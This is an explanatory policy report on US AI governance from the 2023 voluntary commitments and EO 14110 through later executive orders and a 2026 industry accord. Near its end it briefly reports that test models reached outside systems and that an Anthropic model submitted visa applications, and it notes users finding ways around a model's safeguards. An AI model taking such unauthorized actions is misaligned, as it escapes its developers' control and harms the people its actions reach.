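# The Biden White House's July 2023 promise of an AI executive order and bipartisan legislation

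## What the White House promised on July 21, 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden's White House announced that seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. It also said that it was developing an executive order on AI and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Congress passed no law setting binding duties for developers of advanced AI while Biden was in office, and there was still no sign of one in early December 2026.

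The White House set out the companies' eight commitments in full in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to "red-team" new models (attack them to find their flaws), share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, prioritize research on societal harms such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

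### Commitment, order and statute

Commitments, executive orders and statutes differ greatly in legal force, and most of what happened after July 2023 follows from those differences.

The voluntary commitments were public promises by companies. The White House set no penalty for breaking them and, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them. The pledges did have some indirect legal weight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, noted that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and that it has sometimes treated a company's failure to honor its public statements as such a practice. But because that remedy is for misleading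 the public, it would probably not apply to a company that openly withdrew its pledge.

An executive order is a president's written direction, usually to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. The Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's order seizing most of the nation's steel mills during the Korean War because it had neither basis. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, delegates powers over industry to the president for national defense, and EO 14110 later relied on it to require reports from AI developers.

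Executive orders remain in force after a president leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke them at once, without consulting Congress. Richards traced the history of a George H. W. Bush order that required most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

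A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind companies directly or let an agency do so, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also write the terms of an existing executive order into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a president then can't undo them with a new order.

### The wording, and what it left out

Three texts from July 21 contain the promise, some in stronger terms than others. In the fact sheet, archived in an online collection of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration wrote that it was working on an executive order and "will pursue bipartisan legislation", with the aim of making the United States a leader in "responsible innovation".

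In the introduction to the commitments, the White House described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". It also wrote that realizing AI's promise and minimizing its risk "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", which is a stronger claim than a plan to pursue legislation.

Biden spoke for six minutes. According to the White House transcript, he said that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised to keep taking executive action "in the weeks ahead" and to work with both parties on "appropriate legislation and regulation".

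Nobody at the White House said that day what the order would contain, which bill the president wanted or when Congress should pass one. Biden came closest to describing legislation when he recalled his State of the Union address, in which he had asked Congress to limit the collection of personal data, ban targeted advertising to children and make companies put health and safety first. He presented these requests as a lesson from social media, and they had little to do with how companies build and test AI models. He also said he was pleased that "Leader Schumer and Leader Jeffries" were making AI a bipartisan priority. Both are Democrats. Chuck Schumer led the Senate majority and was already planning AI forums for senators, while Hakeem Jeffries led the minority in the Republican-controlled House.

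On the promised bipartisan legislation, one official told reporters that the White House was already talking with members of both parties, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. That is thin evidence of a legislative campaign, though much more would have been unusual on the first day.

Biden also set no date for the order. In August, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, told the Associated Press that she had no timeline beyond "fast", in an interview that Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). Biden signed the order 101 days after the July announcement. That is somewhat longer than "the weeks ahead" suggests, but he had used that phrase about executive action in general.

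### How to judge the promise

Biden could issue the order without anyone's vote, as long as he stayed within his existing authority. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, calling a possible order the White House's "most concrete unilateral power". Only Congress could pass a statute, and by saying it "will pursue" bipartisan legislation, the White House promised only to try.

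The promise raises four questions: whether Biden issued the order, whether it did what the administration had said it would, whether the White House pursued a law, and whether Congress passed one.

It is easy to check whether Biden issued the order, but harder to judge whether it did what officials had said it would, because in July they had said almost nothing about it beyond "responsible innovation". It is probably most useful to judge the order by the tasks it gave to agencies and by the July documents' broader aim of binding obligations.

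An administration can pursue a law with more or less effort. A draft bill, a request to Congress for specific powers, or public pressure for a vote would be good evidence that the White House pursued one. Repeating the phrase "bipartisan legislation" in later fact sheets would be weak evidence. If Congress passed no law, that would not by itself show that Biden broke his word, but it would still matter, because his own White House had written that new laws were necessary and that need would remain unmet.

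### A stopgap until regulation

According to the White House text, the companies "intend" to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect. The clause sets no end date. Because it refers to "regulations", either binding agency rules or duties written into a statute could satisfy it.

In practice, regulation by agencies depended on Congress, because an agency can bind private companies only under powers that a statute gives it. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, acknowledged on the day of the announcement that legislation was needed to bring experts into government, to provide "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable", and to make the administration's actions last. Without a law, nothing definite would replace the temporary pledges, and the word "intend"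 left each company room to change its mind.

The commitments were also narrower than the announcement suggested. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, a group that included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a new system only as capable as GPT-4 would not be covered.

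On September 12, 2023, eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. A second White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". It repeated that an order was in development, now with the aim of protecting "Americans' rights and safety", and said that the White House would "continue to pursue bipartisan legislation". The word "continue" was new and implied that the White House had already begun, but the fact sheet still named no bill.

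The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for new signatories, applied the model-specific pledges to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The change was sensible because a company trailing the leaders might never have released a model that the July wording covered. The duration clause stayed the same.

Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. In the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), the White House said that EO 14110 had "built on" the commitments. The order did not replace them, and its revocation did not cancel them, as Wang and colleagues noted.

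By then, the commitments depended only on each company's willingness to keep them. In March 2025 the Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a page last updated in July 2026, still described how the company was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary pledges.

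### Early criticism and the administration's answer

The most common complaint in July 2023 was that nobody could enforce the pledges. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said many technology companies had failed in the past to "walk the walk" on voluntary promises (O'Brien and Miller, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023).

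Researchers at CNAS welcomed the pledges but found gaps in them. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, especially on security, where a company can comply on paper without adequately reducing the risk. His colleague Paul Scharre objected to the promise that companies would release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company could keep that promise and still publish the weights for anyone to alter. Meta had just released its Llama 2 model that way, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

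Others objected to the choice of participants. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that people with a profit motive should join the conversation but not lead it (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023). Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, worried that established firms would shape the rules to suit themselves and leave newcomers without a say. The White House had been holding listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, and an official said that other companies were welcome to sign. Neither point fully answers the objection, since the seven companies had already agreed to the text.

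Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had to hold companies to their commitments, and added that "we do need legislation". A year later, Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said in an interview on Audioboom that everyone could hold the companies to their word because the companies' reports on their systems were public.

Later evidence only partly supports that answer. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and some secrecy about security is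 reasonable. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. But if enforcement depended on public scrutiny, the public often had too little information.

The administration and its critics largely agreed that a law was needed. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, told Axios that government would have to do "a lot more" and that he thought the companies knew it. Some companies said so publicly, including Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models. Prabhakar said in the Fortune interview that market realities limit how far any company can go, and that government had to meet its own responsibilities in both the executive and legislative branches. When the interviewer asked whether the planned order would include enforceable accountability measures for AI developers, she said only that many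 measures were under consideration.

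## The executive order of October 2023 and how much of it was carried out

EO 14110 consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI tracked it line by line. Their *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 separate requirements, led by more than 50 agencies and other federal bodies. About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, nearly all within a year. The researchers suggested that the White House may have wanted to finish as much as possible before a new president could revoke the order.

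The largest group, 21 requirements, concerned hiring AI specialists into government. Others dealt with civil rights, immigration, consumer protection, privacy and the risk that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Few put duties directly on private companies. The main exception was section 4.2, which required the Commerce Department to make the developers of the most powerful models report to the government. This section came closest to the "binding obligations" the White House had written about in July.

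### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

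Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them from theft;
- how the models performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to share the results of "any" tests they had conducted related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. That wording did not require companies to run the tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have had no results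 on that to share.

Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of linked machines able to train such models) to report its existence, location and total computing power.

### The computing thresholds

Companies could not easily tell before training a model whether its capabilities would meet the definition, so the order set interim thresholds, based on computing power, that Commerce could later change. The order covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations on numbers), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It covered a cluster if it had machines in one data center, network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

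The model thresholds are totals and the cluster threshold is a speed, so dividing one by the other gives a training time. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the smallest cluster covered by the order would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to train the smallest covered general-purpose model. It would reach the threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes, so much smaller clusters, which owners did not have to report, could also train a covered biological model.

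*The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cited a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,000 chips to reach the threshold. But Nvidia's figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, the chip is about half as fast, and the cluster would need about 100,000.

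These thresholds were high for 2023. Almost a year later, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The order mainly targeted the next generation of models.

### Reports without approval

According to the White House transcript, Biden said at the signing that the order would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe" before allowing them to be used. He then explained that companies would have to tell the government about their large systems and share "rigorous independent test results".

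Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models, required no license, and gave Commerce no power to delay a release. A company could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day without violating the section. Companies could also report their own tests instead of independent ones.

Some of the order's opponents exaggerated in the same direction. At a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024 (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said innovators would have to seek the government's permission. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission, though these are fair objections to the order as Biden described it.

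Unlike the July commitments, the section allowed the government to demand specific information, so companies could no longer decide for themselves what to share and when.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It did not say which companies received the survey. In October 2024, the White House reported that companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. The answers were confidential, so outsiders could not see what the companies had disclosed or whether officials had acted on it.

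The order required "ongoing" reporting, which a single survey did not provide. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Every quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it was training a model above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do so within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm that for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that compliance would take all companies a combined 5,000 hours a year.

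The proposal kept the computing thresholds but changed which clusters counted. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, specified that companies should measure computing speed without sparsity, and no longer required the machines to be in a single data center. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the rule might be the most significant US regulation of AI so far, even though it required companies to do little more than send emails and answer questions. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, pointed out that BIS could ask about topics not listed in the rule, and that companies could face civil or criminal penalties for not complying. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic wanted to report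 twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, a little over three months before Trump revoked the order, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The January survey is therefore the only round of mandatory reporting under section 4.2 that Commerce is known to have carried out.

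### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, and Republicans soon objected to its use. In December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the law inconsistent because he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Two months later, 20 state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

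Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the most detailed case at the March 2024 hearing. He argued that the law exists to protect American industry's ability to supply what national defense needs, and that nothing threatened the supply of AI, in which the United States led the world. Even if something had, he said, collecting reports would not increase production. He also argued that a president could not use the law to act ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time. He accepted that the president had authority over much of the rest of the order, and that the order was strongest where it dealt with the government's own use of AI (Chilson 2024, *Chilson Testimony*).

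The reply rests mostly on section 705 of the law, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to administer the law. The section specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense, which Congress has defined to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure. Commerce argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already relied on AI, so the government needed to know which advanced models were coming, whether they were reliable, and how well companies protected them. Bullock added that presidents of both parties had used the law for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis in 2000 and 2001.

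The administration probably had the better argument on the text of the law, because Section 705 is about information. Chilson's point about production would be stronger against the parts that let a president direct contracts or allocate materials.

The critics had a stronger case when they said the reporting was unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the Institute for Law & AI acknowledged that reporting with no end date was new, although it found the main legal objections dubious. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from American companies. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that the law was meant for wars and emergencies, and that the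 new powers had no natural end because AI was not going away.

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order on different grounds. He said that Congress had passed almost nothing, and that when one branch fails to act, another has to. This argument is legally weak, though it may be good politically, because a president does not gain new powers when Congress fails to pass a law.

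No court settled the question. Bullock thought that only a company subject to the rule could probably sue, and none seemed inclined to.

The argument over the Defense Production Act returned in February 2026, with the parties' positions partly reversed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Biden had used only the law's power to gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use its much stronger power to make companies accept and perform contracts. He concluded that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law did not cover AI at all, but did not make every demand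 under it lawful.

### Model testing and the government's own use of AI

Commerce also set up a body that could test models itself. On November 1, 2023, two days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to help carry out the order, according to Stanford HAI's tracker. She named its leaders the following February and, a day later, launched a consortium of companies and other organizations to work with it. By October 2024, the institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing major new models before their release. This testing was closer to what Biden had described at the signing than anything in section 4.2, but it required the developers' consent.

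The July 2023 fact sheet had also promised guidance on how federal agencies should use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued it in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and to test and monitor any AI system that could affect people's rights or safety. A second memorandum, M-24-18, followed in October with rules for buying AI. The administration therefore turned this part of its July promise into binding requirements, though only for the government.

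### How many of the tasks agencies completed

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". That number is plausible. Stanford counted 150 requirements, of which 108 had deadlines, and about 94% of those, or roughly 102, were due within a year. The White House's figure leaves out the 42 requirements without a deadline and a few that were due later. One of the later tasks was to coordinate steps toward making the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory, which could have led to binding rules for industry. Officials had 240 days to do this after the department finished the guidelines in April 2024, which gave them until about the end of December.

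Stanford's researchers could confirm only part of what the White House reported. They looked for agency documents, independent reporting and other public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheets.

| Checkpoint | Due and reported complete by the White House | Fully confirmed by Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (January 2024) | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days (April 2024) | 69 | 49 (71%) |

The gap does not mean that agencies had failed to do the rest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reported that eight of the ten requirements unconfirmed at 90 days were in progress, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence for the other two. Some secrecy was reasonable, for example about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but in other cases there was no obvious reason for it. For example, the Department of Transportation was supposed to have set up an AI working group,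 but the researchers found no specific information about it outside the White House fact sheet.

The White House and Stanford also disagreed about what counted as finished. The White House listed section 4.2 as complete in January 2024, once Commerce had begun demanding information. Stanford listed it as in progress, because the order required continuing reports and Commerce had not said who had to file them. Another part of the order told Commerce only to "propose" regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, so Commerce could complete that task by publishing a nonbinding draft.

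Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed a larger share by the 180-day mark. But Stanford last updated the tracker in June 2024, so it cannot confirm or refute the White House's claim about the full year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checked a smaller set of tasks. Its *Artificial Intelligence* found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 management and hiring requirements it examined, which were due by the end of March 2024.

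Using public data up to October 20, 2024, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had published a plan for complying with OMB's guidance or a written statement about their AI use. Five of the 24 largest agencies missed the deadline, but all five published within several weeks. Only 12% of the agencies covered by a similar requirement in a 2019 executive order had published their plans.

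The results were weaker across the government as a whole. Only 80 of the 266 agencies in the study had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 89% of those officers already had another main job, such as chief information officer. About two thirds of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for money for AI work in the 2025 budget. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 25 said they were writing internal rules for generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards for it worked.

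## The revocation of January 2025 and what remained

Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. He did so in EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. EO 14110 was 59th on the list, between orders on Covid-19 vaccination requirements and sanctions related to the West Bank.

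At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump had promised to cancel the order on his first day in office. Republicans put the pledge in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order stifled AI innovation, as MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported. They also objected that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

### The reasons for revoking it

In EO 14148, Trump complained about diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but gave no reason specific to AI. He gave his reasons three days later in EO 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that certain existing policies were barriers to innovation. In a fact sheet issued with the order, the White House added that EO 14110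 had placed unnecessary burdens on companies developing AI.

The claim about burdens is weak as a description of what the order had done by then, because its reporting section had produced only one mandatory survey. The claim is stronger as a worry about where the order might lead, since some of the order's other tasks could have ended in binding rules for cloud companies and critical infrastructure. Trump did not say in EO 14179 what the "engineered social agendas" were, though he may have meant the old order's civil rights provisions.

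Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, defended the order in a statement to MeriTalk. She said that agencies' work under it had followed bipartisan interest in Congress and largely matched Trump's first-term AI priorities. That comparison is fair for the parts about government use, since Trump had issued an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in his first term. It does not answer the objection to section 4.2, which had no first-term equivalent.

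Federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier. EO 14110 evidently did not stop the government from adopting AI, but these figures do not measure the order's effect on private developers.

### What the revocation changed in law

After the revocation, agencies no longer had to finish the tasks remaining under Biden's order. The memoranda, guidelines and offices they had already created stayed in place until the responsible agency, or an official with authority over it, withdrew them. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many of these efforts was uncertain.

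Trump therefore ordered two reviews. EO 14148 required the directors of the White House's domestic policy and economic councils to review all agency actions taken under any of the 78 cancelled documents. EO 14179, which dealt only with AI, required three presidential advisers to identify actions taken under EO 14110 that might conflict with the new policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. The order allowed for proposals because an agency usually can't repeal a final regulation without first inviting public comment. If a change would take time, agencies had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime.

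The reviewers could keep anything that did not conflict with the new policy, and a good deal survived. Wiley noted that Trump had not revoked two AI-related orders from Biden's last weeks, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity. Trump revoked the data center order in July 2025.

### What became of the order's main products

The reporting requirement fared worst because BIS had not finished its rule, so no regulation remained to enforce once the instruction to Commerce was revoked. The Defense Production Act was still available, as Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 showed, but Trump did not use it to order the reports again.

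The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation. Biden's order had not mentioned it, and the Commerce Department, which had created it within NIST, could keep it without the order. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, found that CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The audit found no public evidence of how other agencies used the results.

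CAISI's access to American models also grew. Its predecessor had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. This access is probably the part of Biden's program that best survived the change of president, although it still depends on the companies' consent.

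OMB's guidance on agency use of AI also remained, with changes. EO 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18. OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on April 3, 2025, ten days late. The new memoranda put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and to test and monitor the systems with the most serious effects on people. A single "high-impact" category replaced the separate categories for systems affecting rights and safety. OMB had to keep some guidance of this kind in place because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it.

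NIST's technical guidance had always been voluntary, so the revocation did not change whether companies had to follow it. In July 2024, NIST had published advice on managing the risks of generative AI, as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The Safety Institute had issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In July 2025, the White House released the AI Action Plan that EO 14179 had called for. The plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change.

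Two less prominent products were still in place in August 2026, according to the Wilson Center. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, had supported more than 600 research teams. A 2024 framework still required many recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that attested that they screened orders, to help prevent the creation of dangerous pathogens. The auditors found no government-wide replacement with the stronger enforcement called for in the Action Plan.

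### Early access under EO 14409

For more than a year after the revocation, Trump's AI policy was mostly about removing obstacles, including state AI laws, which he targeted in a December 2025 order. Then Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find weaknesses in computer networks very quickly. Officials began drafting an order that would give the government 90 days of access to such models before their release. Trump postponed the signing after companies raised concerns about overregulation, and the final text reduced the period to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

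Trump signed EO 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The process it set up has three main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
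3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together.

The 30 days are therefore a maximum, and they come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The order also bars using this process to require a license or approval for new models.

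The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some tasks in EO 14409 resembled those in EO 14110. It also described an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warned that the process could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

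EO 14409 is weaker than section 4.2 in most respects, but it has the advantage of letting officials examine the model itself, whereas section 4.2 gave them a company's account of its own tests. Measured ability is also a more direct sign of danger than the computing power used in training. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Section 4.2 required companies to report training they were still planning, so the government would have learned of a model sooner.

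The process is also hard for outsiders to check. By September the administration had a framework for reviewing models but was keeping it confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of AI policy advocates sent to Trump on September 9, urged him to publish it.

According to the Wilson Center, the administration also used a temporary export control in June to limit access to an Anthropic model for people who were not "US persons", after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service said the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that declined to join the voluntary process could therefore still be compelled to act under another law.

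### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House listed xAI as SpaceX in December. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside systems during testing.

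The accord calls on developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
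- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

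Two weeks later the administration took a firmer tone. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders of Trump's new AI task force told companies to report and fix such behavior immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, began work on a system for companies to report problems. But at its first official meeting on October 15, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

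The accord had no dates. On December 3 the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards were due by January 31, 2027, and the companies would aim to hold a first board committee review by the same date (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House said the companies "will aim" to meet the measures, and the accord sets no clear penalty for missing a date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

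### The old and new arrangements compared

| | Who is covered | What the government asks for | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | 16 companies that signed | Testing, security, information sharing, content markers, public reporting and research | No set penalty; possible action if it misled the public |
| Section 4.2 of EO 14110 (revoked) | Any company above the computing thresholds or otherwise developing a dual-use foundation model | Reports on training, security, model weights, test results and computing clusters | Possible civil or criminal penalties under the proposed rule |
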